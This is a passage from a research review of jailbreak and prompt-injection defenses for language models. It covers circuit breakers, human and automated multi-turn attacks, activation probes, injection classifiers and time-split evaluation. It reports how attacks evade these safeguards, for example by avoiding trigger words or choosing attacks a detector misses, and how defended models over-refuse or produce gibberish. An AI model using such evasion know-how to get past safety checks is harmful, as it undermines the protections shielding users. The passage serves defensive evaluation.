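| Prefilled start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Altered activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

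The last three attacks contribute about two-thirds of the original model's average, and they require more control over the model than a chat user has. Over the other seven rows, the average still fell from 17.8% to 2.4%.

Circuit breakers stopped 96% of the prefilling attacks that had worked before, but only 60% of the PAIR attacks. On Mistral 7B, PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time and TAP-Transfer 17.5%, though both rates were far below those for R2D2. The 9.6% success rate reported for the input embedding attack was too low. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised it to 100% with a few changes to the attack.

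Circuit breakers seemed to make the model only slightly less useful. Llama-3-8B's score for general conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and it refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues also tested the method on manipulated images and on models that use software tools. Attack success rates fell from 91.0% to 14.3% for the images, and from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the model to begin a harmful tool call. They had added image and tool examples to the training data, so these results don't show that training on text alone would carry over to images or tools.

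### How unseen the attacks were

Zou and colleagues describe their test attacks as unseen, and none appeared in training. But they chose the method's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, using ready-made attack cases from the validation set of HarmBench. HarmBench also supplied the harmful requests and several of the attacks for the final test. The test therefore falls somewhat short of the standard for held-out attacks, though the effect is probably small because a handful of settings can't hold much information about particular attacks.

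Zou and colleagues removed training examples that shared too many word sequences with a HarmBench request. Such a filter catches near-copies but can miss paraphrases, so the training data may still have covered the content of the test requests in different words.

They also limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. People usually send a chatbot more than one message in a conversation.

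### Human attackers

Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). The red-teamers tried to get defended models to fulfill 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They worked through a chat window, where they could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies. They had no access to the model's internals and could not write the start of its answer.

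The four defenses were circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training, and DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal even partway through an answer. All four protected versions of Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues left out defenses trained against a particular attack.

Each request went through several stages:

1. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to break the model. If the result was only a partial success, a second person started again from scratch.
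2. A reviewer checked every claimed success against HarmBench's criteria. After a rejection, a third red-teamer could make a new attempt, which another reviewer then checked.
3. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged the approved conversations, and a success counted only if it agreed.

The final check by GPT-4o made the human results conservative, since it rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three open defenses. They also computed an ensemble rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

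| Defense | Humans | Ensemble of six attacks | Best single attack | Humans minus ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 43.4 points |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 65.4 points |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) | 19.6 points |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | not run | not run | – |

The ensemble of automated attacks succeeded far less often than human attackers against circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Adding more automated attacks of a similar kind would probably not have revealed these two defenses' weakness to human attackers.

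Cygnet is a closed model, so Li and colleagues took its automated results, all zero, from the original circuit breaker paper, where the model may have had different standing instructions. The jump from 0% to 70.4% was therefore not measured under equal conditions. The red-teamers reached Cygnet through an API that let them continue after a circuit breaker had triggered, and the 70.4% includes only the 169 requests that succeeded before that point. Another 17 succeeded afterward.

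The human and automated attacks differed in several ways. The automated attacks used one turn, while 91.6% of the successful human jailbreaks on these requests needed more than one. The humans could also change tactics after seeing how a defense responded, and up to three of them worked on the same request. Li and colleagues did not test humans limited to one message, so the study can't separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human ingenuity. On the other hand, a real attacker who wants one specific answer can spend much more than 30 minutes on it.

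There is also no human success rate for the unprotected Llama-3-8B, so although circuit breakers may have made the red-teamers' work considerably harder, we can't tell by how much from the 51.7%. Circuit breakers did best of the four defenses. Cygnet, which had looked stronger on the benchmark, did worse against people, though different red-teamers worked on different defenses and some who attacked Cygnet had already practiced on others. Even so, the benchmark results were a poor guide to how the defenses would do in conversation.

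The red-teamers' comments suggest one reason, which is that the circuit breaker responded partly to sensitive words and not only to the process of giving harmful help. Some wrote that the model collapsed into gibberish at particular words, and that avoiding those words often worked. One added that it could break down on general questions about medicine. These comments are impressions from a voluntary survey.

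Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in RMU, an earlier representation engineering method that disrupts a model's internal states on hazardous topics to remove its knowledge of them. In a test of only 43 questions, people, who had more time per question, recovered biosecurity knowledge 25.6 percentage points more often than the automated ensemble.

### Automated attacks over several turns

Later studies automated the multi-turn attacks, so they could compare defended models with unprotected ones. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves toward a harmful goal. With ten goals and 20 attempts at each, it succeeded 64.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers. For one goal, the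 defended model did worse than the original. Their analysis of internal states fits the objection to the independence premise, since the defended model tended to represent harmful answers as benign when the earlier conversation was included.

Circuit breakers did better in other tests. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, trained their own circuit breakers on single-turn data and found that Crescendo's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 34% to 18%. *D-Judge* (2026) reports that the average success rate of five automated multi-turn attacks fell from 45.6% to 17.0%.

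The reductions range from about a sixth to almost two-thirds, but the tests used different attacks, goals and judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the attacking model back up and retry up to ten times per conversation, which may explain their high attack success rates. They also noticed that the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. Circuit breakers seem to give some protection in longer conversations, but less than the 90% reduction on the original benchmark.

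*D-Judge* also tests a way to strengthen circuit breakers. Automated attackers often use a judge model to score each reply and decide what to try next. The D-Judge defense rewrites the protected model's replies to mislead this judge while keeping their meaning. It lowered the average attack success rate to 10.7% alone and to 3.0% combined with circuit breakers. Human attackers can judge the replies themselves, so the 3.0% figure may not apply to them.

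### Adding answers from multi-turn attacks

The obvious fix is to include multi-turn material in training. Lu and colleagues did this with ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful goal through a series of questions about people or things connected with it. They ran its conversations against another model and added the harmful answers to the circuit breaker training set. They paired each answer with the corresponding single-turn request, leaving out the conversation that had produced it.

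They tested the result on ActorAttack and on two multi-turn attacks that were not used to create the training data, RedQueen and Crescendo. The last column of the table shows how often each model refused harmless prompts from PHTest, a collection of requests that look suspicious.

| Model and training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 13.7% |
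| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 36.5% | 5.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data added | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 5.6% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 14.7% |
| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data added | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 43.7% |
| X-Boundary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 15.0% |

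The new training data also made the models more resistant to both of the other attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, Crescendo's success rate fell from 30% to 12%. ActorAttack's fell further, from 63.0% to 15.5%, as one would expect, since that attack was used to create the training data. The pattern was the same on Mistral 7B.

The added data also made the models refuse far more harmless prompts, which could explain why they resisted more attacks. X-Boundary, the method Lu and colleagues propose, helps to rule out this explanation. It adds harmless requests on sensitive subjects to the retain set, and it uses an extra loss to push the model's states when answering these requests away from its states when refusing. On both models, X-Boundary refused about as many harmless prompts as circuit breakers with single-turn data did, but multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often. Most of the carry-over therefore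 appears not to come from refusing more prompts in general.

This result supports part of the original argument, because training on outputs protected against attacks that the developers had not used. But the harmful goals behind the new answers came from the original circuit breaker data, so that data had already covered the same subjects and was still not enough. Perhaps the model represents an answer that emerges gradually from a conversation differently from a direct answer on the same subject. The larger amount of data could also explain part of the improvement, since Lu and colleagues did not test adding the same number of ordinary harmful answers instead.

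The tests were limited in other ways. All the Crescendo rates are even percentages, which suggests about 50 conversations per model. If so, the drop from 18% to 10% on Llama-3-8B amounts to four conversations. Lu and colleagues used prewritten questions for ActorAttack, so the attack could not adjust to the defense. They also did not repeat the human red-teaming that had exposed the problem.

The repair also didn't work equally well on every kind of model. On a version of Llama-8B that reasons at length before answering, ActorAttack succeeded 83.5% of the time without a defense, 77.5% with circuit breakers and 34.0% with X-Boundary. Even plain harmful requests succeeded almost as often with circuit breakers (52.8%) as without them (55.4%). Lu and colleagues suspect that the internal states of reasoning models are organized differently. Since leading models now often reason before answering,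 this failure matters more than the success on older chat models.

### Other successors and their side effects

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, replaced the rerouting loss with a triplet loss. Rerouting moves harmful states away from their original positions but doesn't specify where they should go, so they could end up near benign ones. The triplet loss pulls harmful states toward one another and pushes benign states away from them. In a test with 80 harmful requests, a strong variant of GCG succeeded 13.8% of the time against the original circuit breakers and never against the new version.

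The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the new version's training data also contained many known jailbreak prompts. Including them removes some of the appeal of the original idea, which was to train without attacks.

Simko and colleagues also tested something close to the independence premise. They translated harmful requests and answers or changed their capitalization, then compared how far each defense moved the model's internal states for the altered and original versions. A ratio of 1 means the defense moved both equally far. With the worst alteration of each request, the ratio averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for the triplet method. These superficial changes therefore weakened the internal effect of circuit breakers by more than a third, though that doesn't mean the attacks succeeded.

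In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that circuit breakers can make a model answer harmless prompts with gibberish, a side effect that the original evaluation had largely missed. They attacked several defenses with 2,000 GCG prompts that they had optimized on 20 models. Circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B blocked all of them, but the same model produced gibberish for 77.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which are meant to sound harmful. On Mistral 7B the figure was 22.1%. The triplet method had the same problem, with 28.4% on Llama-3-8B and 33.6% on Mistral 7B.

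Counting refusals would have missed this, because gibberish is not a refusal. The circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B had a refusal rate on these prompts 48.6 percentage points lower than the original's. Zou and colleagues had also checked for gibberish, but on ordinary requests, which rarely come close to a harmful subject. The later result fits the red-teamers' complaints better than theirs does.

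Wertheizer and colleagues' defense, AnchorRep, trains on only 30 harmful requests and no attacks. It makes the model's internal states on harmful requests less similar to those of another model, on the theory that attacks transfer between models because their states are alike. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded on any of five models, and none of the five produced gibberish on OR-Bench. The defense was less effective against attacks developed directly on the defended model. TAP, which rewrites requests in fluent language, still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 50% without the defense, and on two of the other models it worked as well with the defense as without it. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that changes in meaning can bypass the internal states their method disrupts.

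## Input classifiers and activation probes under random and held-out splits

A simple probe takes minutes to train, so researchers can retrain it on each split of the data and see how much its score depends on the split. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, detectors that were almost perfect on a random split did much worse on data from other sources. Some missed many attacks, and some flagged many harmless prompts.

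### One probe, two ways of splitting the data

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool results, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include everyday instructions and emails from Enron.

Fomin tested each probe in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation randomly divides all the prompts into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. This took 17 rounds, one per dataset, after Fomin merged two datasets built on the same password game.

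| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The reported gaps differ from the difference between the two AUC columns by up to 0.4 points. On Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about one in 500 pairs in the first test and one in six in the second. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer to read based on its accuracy on left-out datasets, so their left-out scores may be slightly too high.

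An official test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't solve the problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on them. The table compares the probe's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset left out |
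|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password game) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (various injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, so the small differences for SafeGuard and Deepset mean little. The differences for the other datasets are large. On Enron, which contains no attacks, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

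It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will fail on. When InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the probe caught 28.7% when reading a middle layer and 64.8% when reading the last. Reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations four tokens later lowered detection on a set of email injections from 71.4% to 29.1%, but raised it on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%.

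*False Sense of Security* (2025) reported that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. In some cases, the probe mislabeled nearly every prompt, which is far worse than guessing.

### Whether the probe recognizes datasets instead of attacks

A probe trained on Fomin's collection could learn to recognize the source dataset instead of malicious content, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. The information needed for this shortcut is available, since a second classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

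That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognizable concept, such as role-play. Accuracy was 89.1% with the original activations instead.

A probe may not use all the information available to it, so Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on particular datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's coefficient retention is

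$$r_j=\min_i\ \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 after training on three datasets. Its weight is 1.9 without the first dataset, 1.6 without the second, and 0.06 without the third. Dividing each by 2.0 gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.03. The feature's retention is the lowest of these ratios, 0.03, because almost all of its weight depends on the third dataset. If its weight had stayed between 1.8 and 2.1, its retention would have been 0.90. A negative retention means that the feature counted toward the opposite label when some dataset was left out.

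Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the two classes would not have identified them as shortcuts.

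Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to attacks, though. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that correctly detects those attempts will lose weight when that dataset is held out. Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password attacks, accounted for six of the shortcuts.

Removing all 14 shortcuts only lowered the probe's average AUC on left-out datasets containing both classes from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, because accuracy still differed by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

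Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how much each changed overall performance on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
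| Giving categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better versions may exist. The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions instead lowered performance by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets must also help to detect attacks. This overlap makes sense because the attacks are part of what makes a dataset recognizable. The remedy had large effects on individual datasets, raising detection of one set of email injections by 21.4 points and lowering detection on InjecAgent by 34.4.

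David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later achieved a modest improvement by adding a short instruction to classify the input after the user's message and applying the probe at the end of that instruction. With each dataset left out in turn, average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the instruction seems to help by making the model sort inputs into classes rather than by telling it what to look for. David and Fomin measured AUC differently from the earlier study, so their gains can't be subtracted from the gaps it reported, and they don't claim to have closed those gaps.

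### Withholding whole types of attack

A held-out dataset can differ from the training data in its attacks, writing style and format at once. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, controlled some of these differences by building 5,441 synthetic prompts from templates. Malicious and harmless instructions appear in the same places in a document, and both use words such as "ignore", so a detector can't tell them apart by position or vocabulary. The detector is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that takes only the text as input.

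On a random split, the classifier labeled every test prompt correctly, but about 70% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test that included three types of attack withheld from training: obfuscation (disguised or encoded text), payload splitting (an instruction divided into parts) and attacks in other languages. Labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on this test.

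The second test also used new documents and new wording, so the withheld types were not the only change. But in a repeat of the experiment, the detector missed only attacks of the withheld types, catching 88.1% of the split attacks and 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. The overall figure of 75.5% therefore depends a good deal on the share of obfuscated attacks in the test.

Akhi then added 24 examples of obfuscation and payload splitting to the training data. Accuracy on a test set of harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of these types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model made a consistent difference. Accuracy also improved on templates that the 24 examples had not used.

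Akhi also wrote 50 harmless instructions in encoded form and tested the detector on them. The detector correctly passed 92.0% of them before it learned from the 24 examples, but only 9.3% afterward. It had learned to treat encoded text as malicious, and the main test could not reveal this because it contained no harmless encoded text. ProtectAI v2, a publicly released detector, had the same weakness. It scored 93.6% on the main test and caught every obfuscated attack in it, but passed only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts.

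Akhi's detector also did poorly on attacks written by people, catching 22.2% of 60 injections from the Deepset collection. ProtectAI v2 caught 36.7%, and a detector trained on other prompts from that collection caught 98.3%.

### New subjects and harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested attacks and harmless prompts separately under several kinds of change. They trained three detectors, using a simple model based on word frequencies, the small language model DistilBERT, and DeBERTa-v3. Each caught at least 96% of 405 obfuscated attacks, but the training data contained the same kinds of obfuscation, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds. Akhi's figure of 18.2% comes from a detector trained without obfuscated examples, though the two studies used different obfuscation methods.

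The detectors made more errors on new subject matter. Shire and Kim tested them on medical, legal, financial and programming text. DistilBERT caught over 99% of attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% in programming, where the word-frequency model caught 91.6%. Both models also flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal passages. DistilBERT's false-positive rate on legal text varied widely between training runs, so its average is only a rough estimate.

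The detectors also flagged many harmless prompts that discuss security, instructions or the behavior of AI models. Shire and Kim collected 872 of these from public datasets. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 31.4% of them, even though its F1 score on familiar data was 0.988. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, but none let any of the three detectors keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. Many of the false alarms had high scores. In one run, DeBERTa-v3 gave almost a third of the harmless prompts in a larger set a score of 0.9 or more.

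Adding similar harmless prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but many false alarms remained on prompts collected from public datasets. Detectors can therefore have a generalization gap on harmless prompts as well as on attacks.

### Released detectors at the same false positive rate

Fomin also tested Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, two detectors from Meta, and asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge each prompt. The table compares each of the three with a probe at the same false positive rate. The probe's figures come from datasets left out of its training.

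| Detector | False positives | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
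| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At matched rates of 3.0% and 4.4%, the probe did better than Prompt Guard 2 on everything except plain harmful requests, but at 0.4% Prompt Guard 2 did better on everything except those requests. According to Fomin's summary, the probe leads on hidden injections at matched rates, but this isn't true at 0.4%, the strictest setting.

The comparison has other limits. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, not injections with innocuous wording. The comparison also didn't control for the training data of Meta's detectors, so their results may include attacks they were trained on. The judge's results varied with its instructions. Across the four versions Fomin tried, it caught 11% to 93% of hidden injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%.

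### Old thresholds and misleading confidence

An operator has to choose a threshold before new attacks arrive. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold for each of three released detectors so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then kept the thresholds fixed while the attacks and harmless prompts changed. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

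| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger version | Prompt Guard 2, smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections typed in directly | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmful content inserted through documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Other instructions hidden in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

False alarms changed too. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents, although its threshold was meant to keep the rate at 1%.

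Biswas emphasizes that the detectors were almost certain when they missed an attack, but this follows largely from their low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack has a score below 0.004, so the detector must give it a probability above 0.996 of being harmless. Where there were enough misses to measure, the average probability was between 0.99 and 1.00.

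Biswas also measured calibration, which is how well scores match real frequencies. Among inputs that a calibrated detector scores at 0.2, about 20% are attacks. Calibration error is usually computed by grouping inputs by score and averaging the difference between each group's mean score and its actual share of attacks. For harmful content inserted through documents, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.062 on all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone, so it gave those attacks an average score of about 0.09.

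The calibration error on attacks alone is less serious than it looks. Attacks made up about 7% of this test, so a detector that gave every input a score of 0.07, regardless of content, would be almost perfectly calibrated overall but have an error of 0.93 on attacks. Despite its low scores, the larger Prompt Guard usually ranked these attacks above harmless documents (AUC 0.894) and caught 78% of them. In a test with few attacks, a low overall calibration error is no evidence that a detector recognizes them.

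### Detectors fitted without jailbreak examples

A detector that has never seen a jailbreak can't have memorized the wording of known ones, and every jailbreak in its test is new to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, developed such a detector, called MTK. It uses 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones as references, and works in three steps:

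1. At each layer of the model, it sorts the reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in this order. If they are also the ten nearest references overall, the average is 5.5. If two harmful references come before all of them, it is 7.5.
3. An anomaly detector, fitted only on harmless prompts, checks whether the list of averages across the layers is unusual.

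Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to resemble harmful prompts in some layers and harmless ones in others. Across ten attacks and four models, MTK's AUC averaged 0.940, and its lowest for any attack-model pair was 0.835. The references and tests were not completely separate, because the jailbreaks were built from requests in AdvBench, which also supplied some of the harmful references.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested MTK on the same four models with twelve sets of jailbreaks, and also trained a simple linear probe on the same references. They set the thresholds on real users' prompts, aiming for false positive rates of 5% and 1%.

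| Model and detector | Average AUC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MTK | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B, probe | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, MTK | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, probe | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

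The AUCs stayed high, but at a 1% false positive rate both detectors missed most attacks. At that rate, the simpler probe caught more attacks than MTK on three of the four models, including two where its AUC was lower.

A detector can have a high AUC for an attack and still miss almost all of it. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one suffix attack but caught only 0.2% of the attack prompts at the 5% setting. If every attack prompt scored above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks. Something close to this happened on Llama-2-7B, where detection of the same attack rose from 11.4% to 100% as the actual false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

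The false positive rate also depended on the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set it on a curated collection, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts.

The choice of references also affected the results. On Mistral-7B, detection of the suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100% across different random selections. Among about 50 selections, those in MTK's released version had the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth, so its published results may be better than a typical selection would give. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers chose them.

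They also replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts that resembled the suffix attack. On Llama-3-8B, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven sets fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral-7B, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other sets from 47.2% to 9.5%.

Averages like these also apply only if the attacker doesn't choose among attacks. On Llama-3-8B, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average at the 5% setting, but an attacker who used only the suffix attack would almost never have been caught. The attacker wouldn't need to invent anything, because Tehabsim and colleagues used published prompts that nobody had optimized against the detectors. Fomin, Akhi, and Shire and Kim also used fixed attacks in their split comparisons, so those comparisons don't measure how well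 a detector holds up against adaptive attacks.

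## Detectors tested on attacks in the order they appeared

In a time split, researchers train a detector on attacks known before a certain date and test it on attacks that appeared later. Leaving a dataset or an attack family out of training doesn't ensure this order, because the training data can still include attacks newer than the ones in the test. Malware researchers used time splits years before anyone applied them to jailbreaks, and found that published scores were often much too high.

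### The precedent in malware detection

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malicious. The table shows how each detector's F1 score depended on the dates of the training and test apps.

| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
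| Divided at random, regardless of date | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training apps older than test apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row shows a realistic test. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training data. In real use, the training data doesn't include new families. The random split also gave the detectors more apps to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

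When malicious and harmless apps come from different periods, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use. A high share of malware in the test can also inflate scores. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even with the apps in the correct time order, but a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

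Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed three rules. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from the same time, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. They also proposed a measure called area under time, which summarizes a detector's scores over $N$ successive test periods:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

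Here $f_k$ is the score in period $k$. If a detector's F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the averages of neighboring months are 0.7 and 0.5, and its area under time is their mean, 0.6.

Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector scored 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although MaMaDroid had the highest score of the three in the original papers. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how long a detector has to last without retraining. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may perform unevenly over time.

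Most security datasets lack the dates needed to test detectors on attacks in the order they appeared. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that data from a single moment can't show change over time, however researchers split it. Most jailbreak collections also lack dates, so Piet and colleagues built one that includes them.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

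Companies rarely release their users' prompts, so Piet and colleagues reconstructed what a chatbot might have received between February and December 2023. Their collection has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable exploits and voted on them. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate how popular each of 76 exploits was on each day. They then drew ten jailbreaks per day, 3,000 in all. Half the time they favored exploits with many votes, as a novice might, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forum data, much of which the team had relabeled by hand. Almost every jailbreak was paired with its own harmful request. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and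 cover the same months.

About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, far more than a real service would see, but this doesn't affect the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also come from different sources, so a detector could score better by picking up on differences between the sources that have nothing to do with jailbreaking.

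The detector was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Trained on the first month only, it caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the last month it caught 94.5%. The 95.8% has a margin of error of 2 points and the 94.5% comes from a single run, so these two figures alone don't show a decline. The rise in missed jailbreaks mentioned earlier, from 0.2% to 5.5%, is clearer evidence.

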